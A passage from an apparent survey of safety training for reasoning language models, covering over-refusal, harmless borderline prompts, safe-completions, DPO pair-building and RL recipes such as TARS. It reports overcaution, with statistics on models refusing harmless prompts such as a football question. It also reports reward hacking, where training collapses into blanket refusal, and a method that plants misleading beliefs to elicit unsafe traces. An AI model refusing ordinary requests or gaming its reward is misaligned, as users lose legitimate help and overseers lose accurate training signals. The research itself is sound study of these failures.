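*Beyond Safe Answers* suggests that a dataset may contain fewer usable prompts for a safer student. The researchers sampled five responses from each of three models to the same 3,000 harmful prompts from STAR-1's larger collection, and kept a prompt only if the safety scores varied for both the traces and the answers. This left about 1,550 prompts for each of the two R1-distilled models, but only 877 for Qwen3-8B. A method that learns from the contrast between a student's better and worse responses learns less when the responses are all alike, so a newer model may need harder prompts as well as more familiar traces.

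## Over-refusal and the use of harmless borderline prompts

Some safety datasets contain only harmful requests, and models trained on them refuse many harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones reduces over-refusal, though it usually makes the models slightly less safe. It is less clear how a model should learn to respond to requests that could be innocent or dangerous, where partial help may be better than a refusal.

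### Why harmful examples alone teach refusal

RealSafe-R1's examples all end in a refusal, so none shows the model checking a request, finding nothing wrong and helping. A student model can fit this data by looking for danger in every prompt and then refusing. Fine-tuning won't correct this, because the training loss can't penalize refusals of harmless requests if the data contains no such requests.

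Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the problem to the harmless parts of harmful requests. Someone who wants help making a fake testimonial video is also asking for help making a video, and training can attach the refusal to both. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it and retrieve them legally. They then trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 chat model, which rarely refused anything, with the loss

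L = α L_harmful + (1 − α) L_harmless,

where α sets the weight on refusing harmful requests. With α = 1, which leaves out the harmless data, the model went from refusing 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests to refusing 100%. With α = 0.2 and general instructions as the harmless data, it still refused 71.4%. That rate fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests to have less in common with the originals. The model was an ordinary chat model, so this is only indirect evidence about reasoning models, but traces that all reach the same verdict should have a similar effect.

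### How often RealSafe-R1 refuses harmless prompts

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested their five student models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the share of safe and unsafe prompts that the models refused outright.

| R1-distilled student | Safe prompts: before | Safe prompts: after | Unsafe prompts: before | Unsafe prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
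| 1.5B | 18.0% | 72.0% | 35.5% | 85.5% |
| 7B | 8.4% | 88.8% | 35.5% | 98.0% |
| 8B | 6.8% | 35.6% | 24.5% | 87.0% |
| 14B | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.5% | 87.0% |
| 32B | 4.8% | 18.8% | 26.5% | 81.0% |

The researchers call this a slight increase in refusals of safe prompts, but that description is hard to reconcile with a 7B model that refuses nearly nine in ten of them. In their published example, the 32B model refuses to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" They suggest a lack of harmless training data may be the cause.

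The 7B model also got worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Its refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts before training, but only 9 points higher afterwards. For the 32B model, the difference grew from 22 points to 62, so it did learn something about which requests to refuse.

The 7B figure may be too high. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the released models on 150 of the same safe prompts, the 7B model refused 36.0% and the 32B model 16.0%. The choice of prompts can't explain the gap between the two 7B results, because even if the 7B model had refused all of the other 100 prompts, its overall rate would have been about 62%. The two groups used different sampling settings. By either result, the 7B model refuses far more harmless prompts than it did before training.

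STAR-1, which also contains only harmful requests, has a similar effect. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found that training on it raised the 7B model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 36.4%. By contrast, more than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered the 8B model's refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 0.4%, but raised its refusals of unsafe prompts only from 24.5% to 25.0%.

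### Why smaller models suffer most

The starting models may matter more than size in explaining how often these models refuse safe prompts. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B models from Qwen's specialised mathematics models and the other three from general-purpose ones. A mathematics model may know less about the everyday situations that make an alarming phrase innocent. Small models may also be worse at using context, and so rely more on alarming words such as "kill". That would fit the general trend in the table, but the 7B model did worse than the 1.5B one. The 8B model also refused less than half as many safe prompts as the 7B model, and one billion extra parameters are unlikely to make that much difference.

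*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2025) tested 29 existing models on borderline prompts and found no consistent link between size and over-refusal. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78.4% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 405B with 56.3%. These models had different safety training, however, so size could still matter when the training data is the same.

Training on harmless examples seems to remove much of the small models' disadvantage. In the Tsinghua tests, the released STAR-1 models refused 34.0% of harmless prompts at 7B and 12.4% at 32B. The student models that Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained on the improved traces and 100 harmless examples refused 6.7% and 7.3% at those sizes. Small models can apparently learn to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones but need examples of the distinction in their training data.

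### STAR-1's harmless variants

Wang, Tu and colleagues noticed the over-refusal and built a second dataset to reduce it:

1. GPT-4o rewrites each of STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests into a harmless one with similar wording or structure. The new request must have no possible misuse. One example in the instructions turns hacking a Facebook account into recovering a locked one.
2. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace and an answer for each new request.
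3. GPT-4o applies the filter described earlier, which leaves 915 examples with full marks. On its five-point scale for willingness to answer, a refusal gets 1 even if it suggests alternatives, and a mixture of refusing and helping gets 3.
4. The student trains on these examples together with the original STAR-1.

An invented pair shows what a student could learn from this. The harmful request is for help forging a landlord's signature on a lease:

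> The user wants to sign as their landlord. That's forgery, and it could bind the landlord to terms they never agreed to. I should refuse and suggest asking the landlord to sign.

The harmless variant asks how to add one's own signature to a lease in a PDF:

> The user wants to sign a lease. Signing for somebody else would be forgery, but this is their own name, so there's no reason to refuse. I'll explain how to add a signature in a PDF reader.

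In the second trace, the model considers a possible harm and rules it out, a step missing from a harmful-only dataset. STAR-1's real variants don't always include this step. In the published example, a request to email a virus to a boss becomes a request to email the boss a link to security tips. R1's long trace covers the subject line, the tone and whether the link works, but not whether the request could be harmful. Such an example still teaches the student to help with emails to a boss, but it doesn't show how to decide whether a doubtful request is harmful.

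Wang, Tu and colleagues averaged the results over two students. The acceptance score on harmless XSTest prompts, which gives half credit for a partial refusal, rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the average reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. They describe the loss of safety as modest. In relative terms, the gap between the acceptance score and 100% shrank by about 30%, while the share of unsafe responses grew by about 60%, from 6.0% to 9.7%.

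### One hundred prompts from XSTest

Zhang, Loye and colleagues got a larger effect from fewer examples. They added 100 harmless XSTest prompts, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, to 1,000 safety examples, then tested the 7B student on 150 other XSTest prompts. Without the harmless examples, over-refusal reached 54.7% for the worst of the three kinds of trace. With them, it was between 6.7% and 12.0%.

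The average attack success rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%, or from two or three successful attacks per 150 attempts to between six and eleven. This increase is small compared with the benefit of a model that can again answer most harmless questions.

However, the gain may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. XSTest has only ten types of safe prompt, and many prompts of the same type resemble one another. Training a student to explain how to kill a computer process also helps prepare it for a question about killing weeds. STAR-1's variants didn't come from XSTest, so the smaller improvement they produced is probably a better guide to what a developer should expect. Settling this would require training on the 100 prompts and testing on borderline prompts from another source.

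### How many harmless prompts, and which ones

Harmless examples make up about 9% of the Tsinghua training sets, 10% of R1-ACT, 48% of STAR-1 with its variants and 55% of SafeChain. These shares predict little about how a student will behave, because the kind of harmless prompt matters too. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), SAFEPATH also mixes in harmless data, but Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found that a 7B model trained with SAFEPATH refused 41.2% of harmless XSTest prompts.

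Xue and colleagues compared two kinds of harmless data, about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training prompts. The table gives results for their Llama 3 model.

| Benchmark | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
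| Hard borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better, though the model still refused most of the hard borderline prompts and became somewhat less safe. Less closely matched examples produced more refusals of both everyday and harmful requests. The researchers detected refusals by keyword, so the rates are approximate, but the differences are large.

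The wording of refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 harmless general instructions. The model answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they deleted the stock refusal sentence from each safety example and left only the reasons, the model answered 71%. When the reasons also named the specific action requested, it answered 80%. Compliance with harmful requests rose only from 2% to between 4% and 5% on two benchmarks.

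Kim and Kim argue that models learn to associate stock sentences with superficial features of the prompts. RealSafe-R1's instruction and the improved Tsinghua version both ask for stock sentences. A reasoning model might be less affected because its trace includes reasons before the refusal, but Kim and Kim didn't test one.

*AdvChain* (2025) changes the traces so that, in some training examples, the reasoning first treats a harmless request as potentially harmful, then corrects the mistake and leads to a helpful answer. This trains the student to recover from needless suspicion, which STAR-1's published variant does not do. *AdvChain* reports less over-refusal than ordinary safety training on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, with a loss of about two points on AIME for each of two students.

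A developer would therefore do better to start with harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones than to aim for a particular ratio. How many to add depends on how much extra risk the developer will accept to avoid refusing ordinary users.

### Refusal or partial help

A choice between refusing and complying works better for requests with one obvious reading than for dual-use requests, where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one could help someone do damage. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of o3, which the company had trained to refuse or comply. The model fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The wording changed how the model judged the user's intent, but the answer would have been equally dangerous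 in both cases.

OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, trains the model to judge its own output. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the traces now choose between a full answer, a "safe completion" that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count towards h. With made-up scores, a detailed but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model does best by helping as much as the policy allows.

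Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers judged the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. When its responses were unsafe, the content was usually less dangerous.

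Helpfulness, as scored by an automated grader, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one. OpenAI also reports slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about illicit activity.

These results suggest that partial help is the better target for a capable model, but it may be risky for the small student models in open projects. Traces that rejected a harmful request while keeping its framing made the Tsinghua student models easier to attack. Keeping a jailbreak's fictional character differs from giving a general answer to a dual-use question, but both require the student to comply with part of a prompt and stop there. Yuan and colleagues say their method seems especially well suited to stronger models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach,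 keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

STAR-1 gives student models few examples of partial help, because its harmful requests are clear-cut and the filter for the harmless variants removes answers that partly refuse.

### Newer borderline prompts

*FalseReject*, which researchers at Amazon and Ohio State University released in May 2025, is built around partial help. Its 16,000 prompts sound harmful but have a harmless reading. One language model writes a prompt using people, objects and ideas found in toxic requests, and another tries to judge whether it is unsafe. *FalseReject* keeps the prompt only if at least one of a pool of models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless.

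For the reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1 follows a fixed plan to answer each training prompt. It separates the safe and unsafe readings, answers the safe one in detail, explains its concerns about the unsafe one and ends with a note of caution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained five base models on a mix of 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general reasoning examples. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate on StrongREJECT rose from 38.3% with the general examples alone to 100% with the mix, although the added prompts were all meant to be harmless. On OR-Bench's hard borderline prompts, the rate rose from 98.3% to 100%.

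However, the scoring makes the method look better than it is. Safe partial help counts as a success for both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model could score 100% on both types by answering every prompt with the same careful discussion of its harmful and harmless readings. The results show that the models avoid bare refusals and dangerous answers, but they don't measure how often innocent questions get a straightforward reply.

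Newer models also need harder tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that the older over-refusal tests were close to saturated. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research and adds 15 that a model should refuse, so a model can't look well calibrated just by answering everything.

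Partial help also complicates the scoring of these tests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1 to 5, and a response that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative gets a mild 2. Under XSTest's usual rules, a response that offers only alternatives counts as a full refusal, so a student model trained to redirect users could look as overcautious as one that only apologises.

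## Preference training on pairs of traces

In four projects from 2025 and 2026, researchers fine-tuned student models on safety reasoning traces and then trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO made most of the students safer against disguised requests, although fine-tuning had usually helped more. The hard part is finding pairs of traces that differ in a useful way.

### How DPO works

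Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here p is the student's probability for a response, p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually saved just before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each ratio measures how much more likely the student is than the frozen copy to write that response. The loss falls as the better response's ratio rises relative to the worse one's, and a larger β keeps the student closer to the frozen copy.

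A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the difference inside the outer brackets. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the student still orders wrongly.

A reasoning model's response includes a long trace, and DPO attaches one label to the whole response. DPO makes wording that appears in both traces more likely in one and less likely in the other, so much of the effect cancels out. The label doesn't show which sentence made a trace worse, a weakness that *Beyond Safe Answers* also points out.

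### AIDSAFE's planted beliefs

Developers usually build pairs by sampling several responses from the fine-tuned student and taking the best and worst. Kumarage and colleagues tried this with the Mistral model they had trained on AIDSAFE's traces, using 3,000 new BeaverTails prompts and Google's guard model ShieldGemma to rank the responses. Claude then scored how well the traces followed the policies, and both sides scored high, with very little between them. For the earlier request for a text that tricks an elderly man out of his banking password, an invented pair might run:

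> Better: This is fraud, and it would cost the man his savings. I should refuse and mention how to spot these scams.

> Worse: The user wants to deceive someone into revealing a password. That breaks the rule on fraud, so I can't help.

A student can learn little from that contrast. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes a related problem with high-quality responses, which become harder to collect as a model improves.

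Kumarage and colleagues' answer was an "ear-whisperer", a second copy of Mistral that writes misleading beliefs. They put one of these in front of the prompt when sampling the rejected trace, and sampled the selected trace as usual. If the planted belief was that relatives often need to recover an older person's account, the rejected trace might become:

> He's probably helping his father get back into his account, so the rule on fraud doesn't apply. I can write the message.

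The ear-whisperer improved over 100 rounds. In each round, the target model answered malicious prompts with and without the planted belief, ShieldGemma scored the harm in both answers, and the researchers used the difference to update a bank of example beliefs. They call the resulting separation between selected and rejected traces substantial but give no figure in the text.

Training on these pairs raised the share of safe responses on WildChat from 86.0% to 94.2%. Scores on BeaverTails and the jailbreak test were already high and rose by only about one point each. However, the model answered 80.7% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 91.8%, a drop larger than any of the safety gains.

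Training on ordinary sampled pairs did worse. Safety reached 100%, but the model answered as few as 51.8% of the harmless prompts, possibly because two traces that reason equally well differ mainly in how firmly they refuse, and a guard that scores only harm will favour the firmer one.

A model with strong safety training tends to resist planted beliefs. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, avoids this problem by corrupting good traces. Gemini 3.0 Pro introduced one of five kinds of error into each trace, which gave 3,000 flawed examples. The researchers then trained another model to write flawed traces in the same way and produced 18,654 pairs.

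### SaRO: the earlier the correction, the better

Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SaRO*, rank traces by how soon they turn to safety:

1. They fine-tune a base model on 10,505 examples with traces written by GPT-4o. About 8,000 of these are general instructions.
2. They take 580 harmful BeaverTails prompts that already have both safe and unsafe responses. GPT-4o writes traces leading to the safe responses, and a Qwen model without safety training writes traces leading to the unsafe ones. This gives 2,188 pairs.
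3. GPT-4o splits each unsafe trace into steps and adds a safety reflection at each step, producing versions that correct themselves at different points. Every corrected version ends in the safe response.
4. They rank versions with earlier corrections higher, which gives another 11,598 pairs.
5. They run DPO on the first set of pairs and then on the second, mixing in general helpfulness pairs to protect the model's other abilities.

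An unsafe trace with three steps yields three corrected versions, which together with the original form up to six ranked pairs. In many of these pairs, both traces begin badly. Such pairs may still be useful. *Decomposing the Delta* cites earlier work in which models improved after training on pairs of wrong traces, one with fewer mistakes than the other.

AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, succeeded against the Llama 3 8B student 47.3% of the time after fine-tuning, 33.1% after training on the first set of pairs, and 22.6% after both sets. For Qwen2 7B, the rates were 33.7%, 23.8% and 11.7%. Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts hardly changed, while Qwen's rose from 3.7% to 5.2%.

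Mou and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the Llama student's traces on 200 WildJailbreak prompts for reflection or self-correction. It found either one in 122 traces after fine-tuning, 175 after training on the first set of pairs and 194 after training on both sets. The students seem to have learned the intended habit, but it is less certain that the ranking by timing taught it, because students trained on both sets saw more than six times as many pairs as those trained on the first set alone.

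### STAIR: comparing single steps

Another way to deal with long traces is to compare one step at a time. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned two chat models on just under 20,000 examples, about half of them on safety, that GPT-4o had rewritten as titled reasoning steps. The models then generated their own preference pairs through Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a partial response and scores each step by the answers it leads to.

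At each point the model proposes four possible next steps, and the search budget is 200 iterations per prompt. The model rates its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1, and each answer gets the reward

R = 2S + S × H.

A safe answer (S = 1) gets a reward of 3 if it is as helpful as possible and 1 if it is a bare refusal with the lowest helpfulness score. For an unsafe answer (S = −1), the reward falls from −1 to −3 as helpfulness increases, so every safe answer gets a higher reward than any unsafe one.

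The search passes these rewards back to the steps that led to each answer, giving each step a value. Two candidate steps form a pair if they follow an identical opening, their values differ by enough, and the better step is itself good. DPO then compares only those two steps, with the shared opening as context, so the opening no longer adds noise to the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 10,000 safety and general prompts, and built new trees with the improved model each time. They don't report the number of pairs. In a useful control, they trained the Llama 3.1 8B student for one round on equal numbers of examples drawn from the same trees in different ways. The harm score below, from 0 to 1, is the average on StrongREJECT under two jailbreak methods.

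| Training after the initial fine-tuning | Harm score | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 85.5% |
| More fine-tuning, on whole traces | 0.38 | 87.0% |
| DPO on whole traces | 0.33 | 92.5% |
| DPO on single steps | 0.30 | 94.0% |

More fine-tuning didn't reduce the harm score, but DPO did, both on single steps and on whole traces, so the contrast between responses seems to help. Single steps worked slightly better than whole traces.

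Later rounds brought larger gains, to 0.20 and then 0.12. Those rounds also added 1,000 and 2,000 jailbreak prompts, which probably contributed. But a model trained on all the prompts in a single round reached only 0.27, so repeating the search with a better model also helped.

The safety tests don't measure over-refusal, since Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest. The Qwen student may have become more prone to it in the last round, when its score on InfoFlow, a test of how models handle private information, fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The researchers attribute another method's low score on InfoFlow to refusals of harmless questions about privacy.

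### Weighting the trace and the answer

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) keep whole responses but split each into its trace and its answer. They began with 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones. GPT-4o received each question with its finished answer and wrote a rationale connecting the two, so the traces justify existing answers. For harmless questions, the rationale also explains why the question is safe.

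After fine-tuning on this data, about 15% of the students' remaining failures had sound reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning followed by a safe one. Standard DPO gives each response a single label, so it can't distinguish errors in the reasoning from errors in the answer.

To build pairs, the student answers jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak five times each. GPT-4o scores the harm in the whole response, in the trace alone and in the answer alone, from 0 to 1. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ by more than 0.5. Let d_trace be how much more harmful the worse response's trace is than the better one's, and d_answer the same difference for the answers. The weights are

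w_trace = d_trace / (d_trace + d_answer) and w_answer = d_answer / (d_trace + d_answer),

and the loss is

L = w_trace L_trace + w_answer L_answer,

where L_trace and L_answer are DPO losses for the two parts. If the traces differ by 0.2 and the answers by 0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and most of the correction goes to the answer. The formula can also produce a negative weight, when the response that is better overall contains the more harmful answer. Training then favours the other response's answer, which is the safer one. The researchers scale both weights down to keep training stable.

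They compared this with standard DPO by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same pairs and testing it on SORRY-Bench, which rewords harmful requests in 20 ways. Average attack success was 1.83% with standard DPO and 0.81% with the weights. About four fifths of that gap comes from requests in codes and ciphers, where the rate fell from 4.32% to 0.11%. Results under standard DPO varied widely between codes, so their average may depend on one or two of them. Plainly worded requests succeeded 1.82% of the time with either method.

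The weights also depend on an unreliable measurement. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, GPT-4o's new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for traces. *Beyond Safe Answers* extends the same idea by ranking several responses separately on trace and answer. It adds a joint target based on the weaker of the two parts, so a safe answer can't make up for an unsafe trace, and adjusts for traces being much longer than answers.

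### What the pairs add to fine-tuning

The table shows how often attacks succeeded at each stage for SaRO and Alignment-Weighted DPO, and the StrongREJECT harm score for STAIR. Lower is better throughout.

| Method, student and test | Before | Fine-tuned on traces | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaRO, Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 83.4% | 35.2% | 27.8% |
| SaRO, Qwen2 7B, PAIR | 40.2% | 43.9% | 23.2% |
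| STAIR, Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| STAIR, Qwen2 7B, jailbreaks | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Weighted DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Weighted DPO, Mistral 7B, SORRY-Bench | 41.4% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than preference training in every row except SaRO's Qwen2. That exception is partly an artefact, because fine-tuning the same base model on general instructions alone raised PAIR's success rate to 87.9%. The safety traces therefore prevented a much larger rise.

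Preference training adds least where the fine-tuned model already gives few unsafe responses. On ALERT, a benchmark of mostly plain harmful requests, SaRO's fine-tuned Llama student gave unsafe responses 1.7% of the time, and preference training reduced that to 0.3%.

The pairs may not always need traces. Hu and colleagues ran DPO on BeaverTails answers without reasoning, and attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded 1.0% of the time, nearly as low as with their full method. The traces made more difference on Llama 2 7B, where attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time after DPO on plain answers and 3.4% after weighted DPO. In SaRO's tests, DPO on plain answers barely helped, lowering WildJailbreak's success rate from 39.8% to 36.2% for Llama and from 32.2% to 31.8% for Qwen.

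Most of these before-and-after figures also mix the effect of the pairs with that of extra prompts. Hu and colleagues' pairs, for example, all come from jailbreak prompts. STAIR's control avoids this, and the next section covers a matched comparison that includes reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap given the over-refusal results for AIDSAFE's student.

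All four projects trained ordinary base or chat models, so their results are only indirect evidence about R1-distilled students. Building pairs could be easier for the distilled students, because they still give many unsafe responses, so a developer wouldn't need to plant beliefs to find a bad trace.

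## Reinforcement learning in open recipes

DPO learns from pairs of responses collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student keeps writing new responses as it trains, so it can find good answers that no teacher supplied. It can also find shortcuts, the easiest of which in safety training is to refuse everything. Open projects try to prevent this by adding harmless prompts and scoring them differently. In several tests, RL with such precautions made small models safer than fine-tuning did, though good fine-tuning data can still beat a plain RL run.

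A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a model can't reliably earn the reward without solving it. But a harmful request has many acceptable responses, so a reward for harmlessness scores a thoughtful redirection, a bare apology and an empty response equally. The last two need no reasoning, so training can teach the model to stop reasoning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University designed a recipe to address this problem, called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They described it in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* and released the model and code.

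### How TARS works

The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is an ordinary chat model, so it first needs a short round of fine-tuning to learn to write reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training data by responding four times to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and removing the empty traces left about 3,600 examples. These traces don't have to be safe, because they are meant to teach the format and a range of ways to think about a request, which RL can then strengthen or weaken.

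The model is still imperfect at this stage. In one published trace, a user asks for the most profitable legal interest rate for payday loans. The model gives the legal maximum as 36%, then suggests charging 38% or 39%.

Kim and colleagues limited this stage to three passes over the data at a low learning rate. Six passes at a higher rate produced stronger safety behavior, but the model then explored less during RL and ended with a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

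The RL stage uses 2,000 prompts and no example responses. Some of the harmful prompts come from two publicly available safety datasets, WildJailbreak and Aegis. The rest come from an automated search for prompts that the fine-tuned student handles badly. Half of the harmless prompts are general instructions, and the other half are borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench. The researchers trained separate models with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the 2,000.

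Training uses GRPO, with eight responses to each prompt. The reward is

r = f × s for a harmful prompt, and r = f × h for any other prompt.

The format score f is 1 if the markers around the trace are present and in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The safety score s is based on OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If the highest rating m is below 0.1, s is 1. Otherwise, s = 1 − m. The helpfulness score is h = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the answer's score from an open reward model called GRM, so h is between 0 and 1.

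The table works through three responses with made-up ratings. All three have a properly formatted trace, so f = 1.

| Request | Response | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter to frighten a witness | Refuses | m = 0.03 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Write a letter to frighten a witness | Writes the threat | m = 0.85 | 1 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.15 |
| Kill a frozen Python process | Refuses | g = −2 | 1 × 0.12 = 0.12 |

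If the model explained how to end the process and GRM gave the answer a 2, the reward would be 0.88. Refusing therefore gets a high reward for the letter request but a low one for the process request, so the model has to tell the two apart to do well on both. Any of these responses would get a reward of 0 if a marker were missing.

If seven of the eight responses refuse to write the threatening letter and one writes it, each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the letter gets about −2.6, so the update mostly pushes the model away from writing the letter.

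Kim and colleagues also tried using GRM instead of the moderation classifier for harmful prompts. This gave a similar balance between safety and over-refusal, but separate rewards let them reach higher safety if they accepted more refusals. Adding the borderline prompts reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe.

### Collapse into refusal

In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon levelled off near its maximum, and the responses became much shorter. They call this reward hacking.

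One example is the question "How do I shoot a goal in football?" In the model trained only on harmful prompts, the reasoning trace raises the possibilities that someone wants to injure another player or that the question is about a video game, concludes that instructions would be risky either way, and ends in a refusal. The student model seems to adopt the shortest kind of reasoning in its fine-tuning data. When the data included empty traces, it learned to leave its trace empty and refuse.

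When half the training prompts are harmful, the TARS model reasons for longer and answers the question, but some of its advice is poor, such as keeping your feet still and aiming for the top of the crossbar. GRM scores general preference and doesn't check facts, so its reward can restore the model's willingness to help without making the help good.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which a defence trained only on adversarial prompts learned to put a refusal at the start of responses even when the prompt was harmless. In the paper's example, the added refusal stops Llama 3.1 70B from solving a school mathematics problem that it otherwise answers correctly.

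### TARS against fine-tuning and DPO

To find out whether the gains came from RL or from reasoning, Kim and colleagues trained three other sets of models on the same prompts, with roughly the same amount of computing:

- **Fine-tuning with reasoning.** DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight traces and answers for each prompt, and the student learned to reproduce them.
- **DPO with reasoning.** The researchers ranked eight responses to each prompt with TARS's reward and formed four pairs. The loss also included an ordinary fine-tuning term for the better response.
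- **RL without reasoning.** The student received the same rewards as in TARS, but the researchers left traces out of both stages.

They measured safety on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench under four automated attacks, and over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts. TARS had the best trade-off between the two. RL without reasoning came next, ahead of fine-tuning with reasoning, so in this comparison rewarding the student's own answers helped more than training it to copy reasoning traces. Changing the share of harmful prompts shifted how helpful or cautious the RL models were, but hardly affected the safety of the models trained with fine-tuning or DPO.

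The fine-tuned models were probably weaker than they needed to be. Kim and colleagues don't mention giving R1 a safety instruction, and SafeChain and the Tsinghua study had shown that traces generated without one make poor training data. The learning rate was also ten times the one used in TARS's own fine-tuning stage. The researchers tried keeping only the 8 of 16 responses that TARS's reward scored highest, at two learning rates, but safety remained low. They didn't try traces written by a model that was shown a policy, as STAR-1's were. The comparison is good evidence that RL beats copying R1's ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't show whether RL beats fine-tuning on the best data.

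TARS also had a better trade-off than Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than five times its size. TARS did slightly better than a Llama 3 8B model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

### Longer reasoning where the request is less clear

Kim and colleagues call TARS adaptive because the length of its traces varies with the kind of request. The table lists average trace lengths in tokens on SORRY-Bench for the model trained on a mix of prompts, half of them harmful.

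| Topic | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes and other legal wrongs | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

A request for hate speech is easy to judge, while the right response to a request for legal or technical advice depends on its details. When a user asks how to remove a driver-assistance system from a car, the model's reasoning covers the law, the need for a professional and the reasons an owner might want it removed. But answer length grows nearly fourfold between the top and bottom rows, much more than trace length does. The model usually refuses hate speech in a few sentences and gives advice at length, so some of the longer reasoning is probably planning for a longer answer.

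The traces appear to help under attack. Under the PAIR attack, almost all of TARS's responses had a properly finished trace, and 94.5% of those were safe, compared with 73.0% for the model fine-tuned on R1's traces.

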